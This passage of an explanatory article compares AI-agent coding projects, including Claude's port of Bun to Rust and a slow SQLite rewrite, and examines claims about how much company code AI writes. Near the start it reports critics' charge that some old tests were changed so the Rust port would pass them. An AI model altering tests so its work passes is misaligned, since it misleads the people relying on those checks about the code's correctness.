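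According to heise's *Claude Rewrites Bun Codebase in Rust*, critics objected that some old tests had been changed so that the new version would pass them, and that Claude had made heavy use of Rust's `unsafe` keyword, which permits operations whose memory safety the compiler can't check. The use of `unsafe` matters because Sumner switched languages largely to prevent memory errors. The test changes would be serious if the original tests had caught real faults, but some may have checked details specific to Zig.

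Practical use answers part of this criticism. Anthropic has included the Rust version in Claude Code since 17 June. Startup became 10 percent faster on Linux, and otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. A badly broken port would have caused problems for many users within days. As in MirrorCode, though, the original program already defined what the new one should do, and here the agents could also copy its structure.

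### The slow SQLite rewrite

Good test results don't guarantee a useful program, and critics of AI coding often cite an AI's rewrite of the database engine SQLite in Rust as proof. In the usual account, the code passed all its unit tests but was 3.7 times as long as SQLite and ran 2,000 times slower.

The benchmark behind the story found the rewrite more than 20,000 times slower than SQLite on one operation, looking up the rows of a 100-row table by their primary key, the column that identifies each row. SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds and the rewrite took about 1,815. SQLite stores a table in order of such a key and can go almost straight to the right row. The rewrite didn't recognise the key, so it read the whole table for every lookup.

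That mistake makes a lookup at most about 100 times slower, because the program reads 100 rows instead of one. Other inefficiencies must account for a further factor of about 200. The mistake would slow lookups more in a larger table, because reading every row of a million-row table takes 10,000 times as long as reading 100. It wouldn't slow operations that have to read the whole table anyway. So neither 2,000 nor 20,000 is a general measure of how much slower the rewrite is.

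The rewrite is still a real example of a risk that ProgramBench acknowledges, which is that a program may give the right output far too slowly to be useful. It returned the correct row for every lookup, so it would pass a test that checked only the answer.

### One checklist for five projects

| Project | Lines written | Reused | Working behaviour | Performance | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
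| C compiler | 100,000 | GCC for one boot stage, assembly and linking | Builds Linux and other large programs | Output slower than GCC's without optimisation | Tests, set-up and some design |
| FastRender | Over 1 million | Parts of Servo, Taffy, QuickJS | Shows pages with visible errors | A little slow to display pages | Instructions and the agent system |
| SQLite rewrite | 3.7 times as many as SQLite | SQLite's design | Passes its unit tests | Over 20,000 times slower on one operation | Unclear |
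| SWB | 400,000, plus tests | General-purpose libraries | One person reads websites with it | No speed figures | Choice of sites, one management decision |
| Bun port | Over 1 million | Bun's design and tests | Runs in a commercial product | Startup 10% faster on Linux | Monitoring and changes to the process |

All five projects are far above a threshold of 10,000 lines, so under that rule they all count as equally substantial, including the port that runs in a commercial product and the database that is too slow to use.

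The result is different under a rule that the agents must write the core of the program themselves. The compiler and SWB qualify, but FastRender is doubtful because of Servo and Taffy. The SQLite rewrite and the Bun port qualify if only copied code counts as reuse, but not if copying a design also counts.

If a program counts as non-trivial only when somebody relies on it, only Bun clearly passes. SWB is borderline because its only known user is its owner. The C compiler does difficult work, but Carlini doesn't consider it a drop-in replacement for an established compiler. Bun is also the only one that passes if the program must run at a competitive speed.

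A ranking that gave the most weight to independence from human experts would be almost the reverse. SWB would be the strongest case, and Bun would be one of the weakest because its creator watched over the agents for days. No project passes every rule, and the two with the best claims, SWB and Bun, have nearly opposite strengths.

In each case, the agents could also check their work against a reference, such as GCC, Chromium, the web standards or an older version of the program. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, a case study from August 2026, is unusual because its agent had no such reference. The agent changed a 717,725-line application so that an AI system's answer keeps arriving after the user closes the panel that shows it. It wrote a specification, checked it 14 times against the existing code, implemented it and then checked the new code 17 times. Through these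 checks, the agent corrected 201 defects before anybody ran the program.

The work took three days and cost $2,430. The author, who also built the agent, saw no bugs in about thirty sessions of use but admits having no way to know whether the agent chose the right design. The paper's title gives the size of the whole application. The two commits behind the change added 34,770 lines, which is about a twentieth of that size but a large change by the standards of SWE-bench.

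### What "AI writes 90 percent of our code" counts

Companies also make claims about the share of their code that AI writes. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That autumn, he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but not uniformly.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disagreed, based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of the lines the company merged, meaning lines added to a codebase other people might use. The share was probably closer to 90 percent if every useful line counted, including scripts run once and thrown away.

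A simple formula shows how both figures can describe the same company:

share = (A + S) / (M + S)

M is the number of merged lines, A is the number of those that AI wrote, and S is the number of throwaway lines, assuming AI wrote them all. If M is 1,000 and A is 500, the AI share is 50 percent without throwaway code. If S is 4,000, including those lines raises the share to 4,500 out of 5,000, or 90 percent, although the merged code is the same. Redwood Research also excluded synthetic data and the code that models write during training. An AI company generates so much of this that including it could push the share close to 100 percent.

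By late 2026, Anthropic had a much stronger basis for the claim. It stated in its prospectus that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its new code, measured by code contributions in September, according to Linford (2026) in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*. "Contributions" suggests code that entered the company's repositories, which would make the figure comparable with Redwood Research's 50 percent. But a repository can also hold experiments, generated files and one-off scripts, so the word alone doesn't show which kinds of code were counted.

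The filing also puts daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. If Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of that, the other 10 percent would be over 4.5 times as much code per engineer as in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review AI are unlikely to type that much more than before, so either Claude's share is well above 90 percent or much of the remainder is code that nobody typed, such as the output of other tools.

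A 45-fold increase in code also overstates the increase in progress. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate. Redwood Research had guessed in 2025 that having AI write 90 percent of code would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with little value.

AI's share of code can rise without people writing less. Buntz quotes Cursor's chief operating officer, Jordan Topoleski, on an insurance company that went from about 150,000 lines a week to 800,000. If its developers still write 150,000 lines a week, AI's share is 81 percent. The company's code review and release systems were breaking under the extra volume, so some of those lines probably made the software harder to maintain.

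Even a share of 100 percent doesn't show how much of the engineering AI did. OpenAI built the advertising product for ChatGPT with no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026). But its engineers managed the agents, reviewed their changes in batches, and used several layers of tests to catch poor code and unsafe actions. A company could report 100 percent whether its engineers designed every function and had AI type each one, or an agent built the whole product from a one-sentence request.
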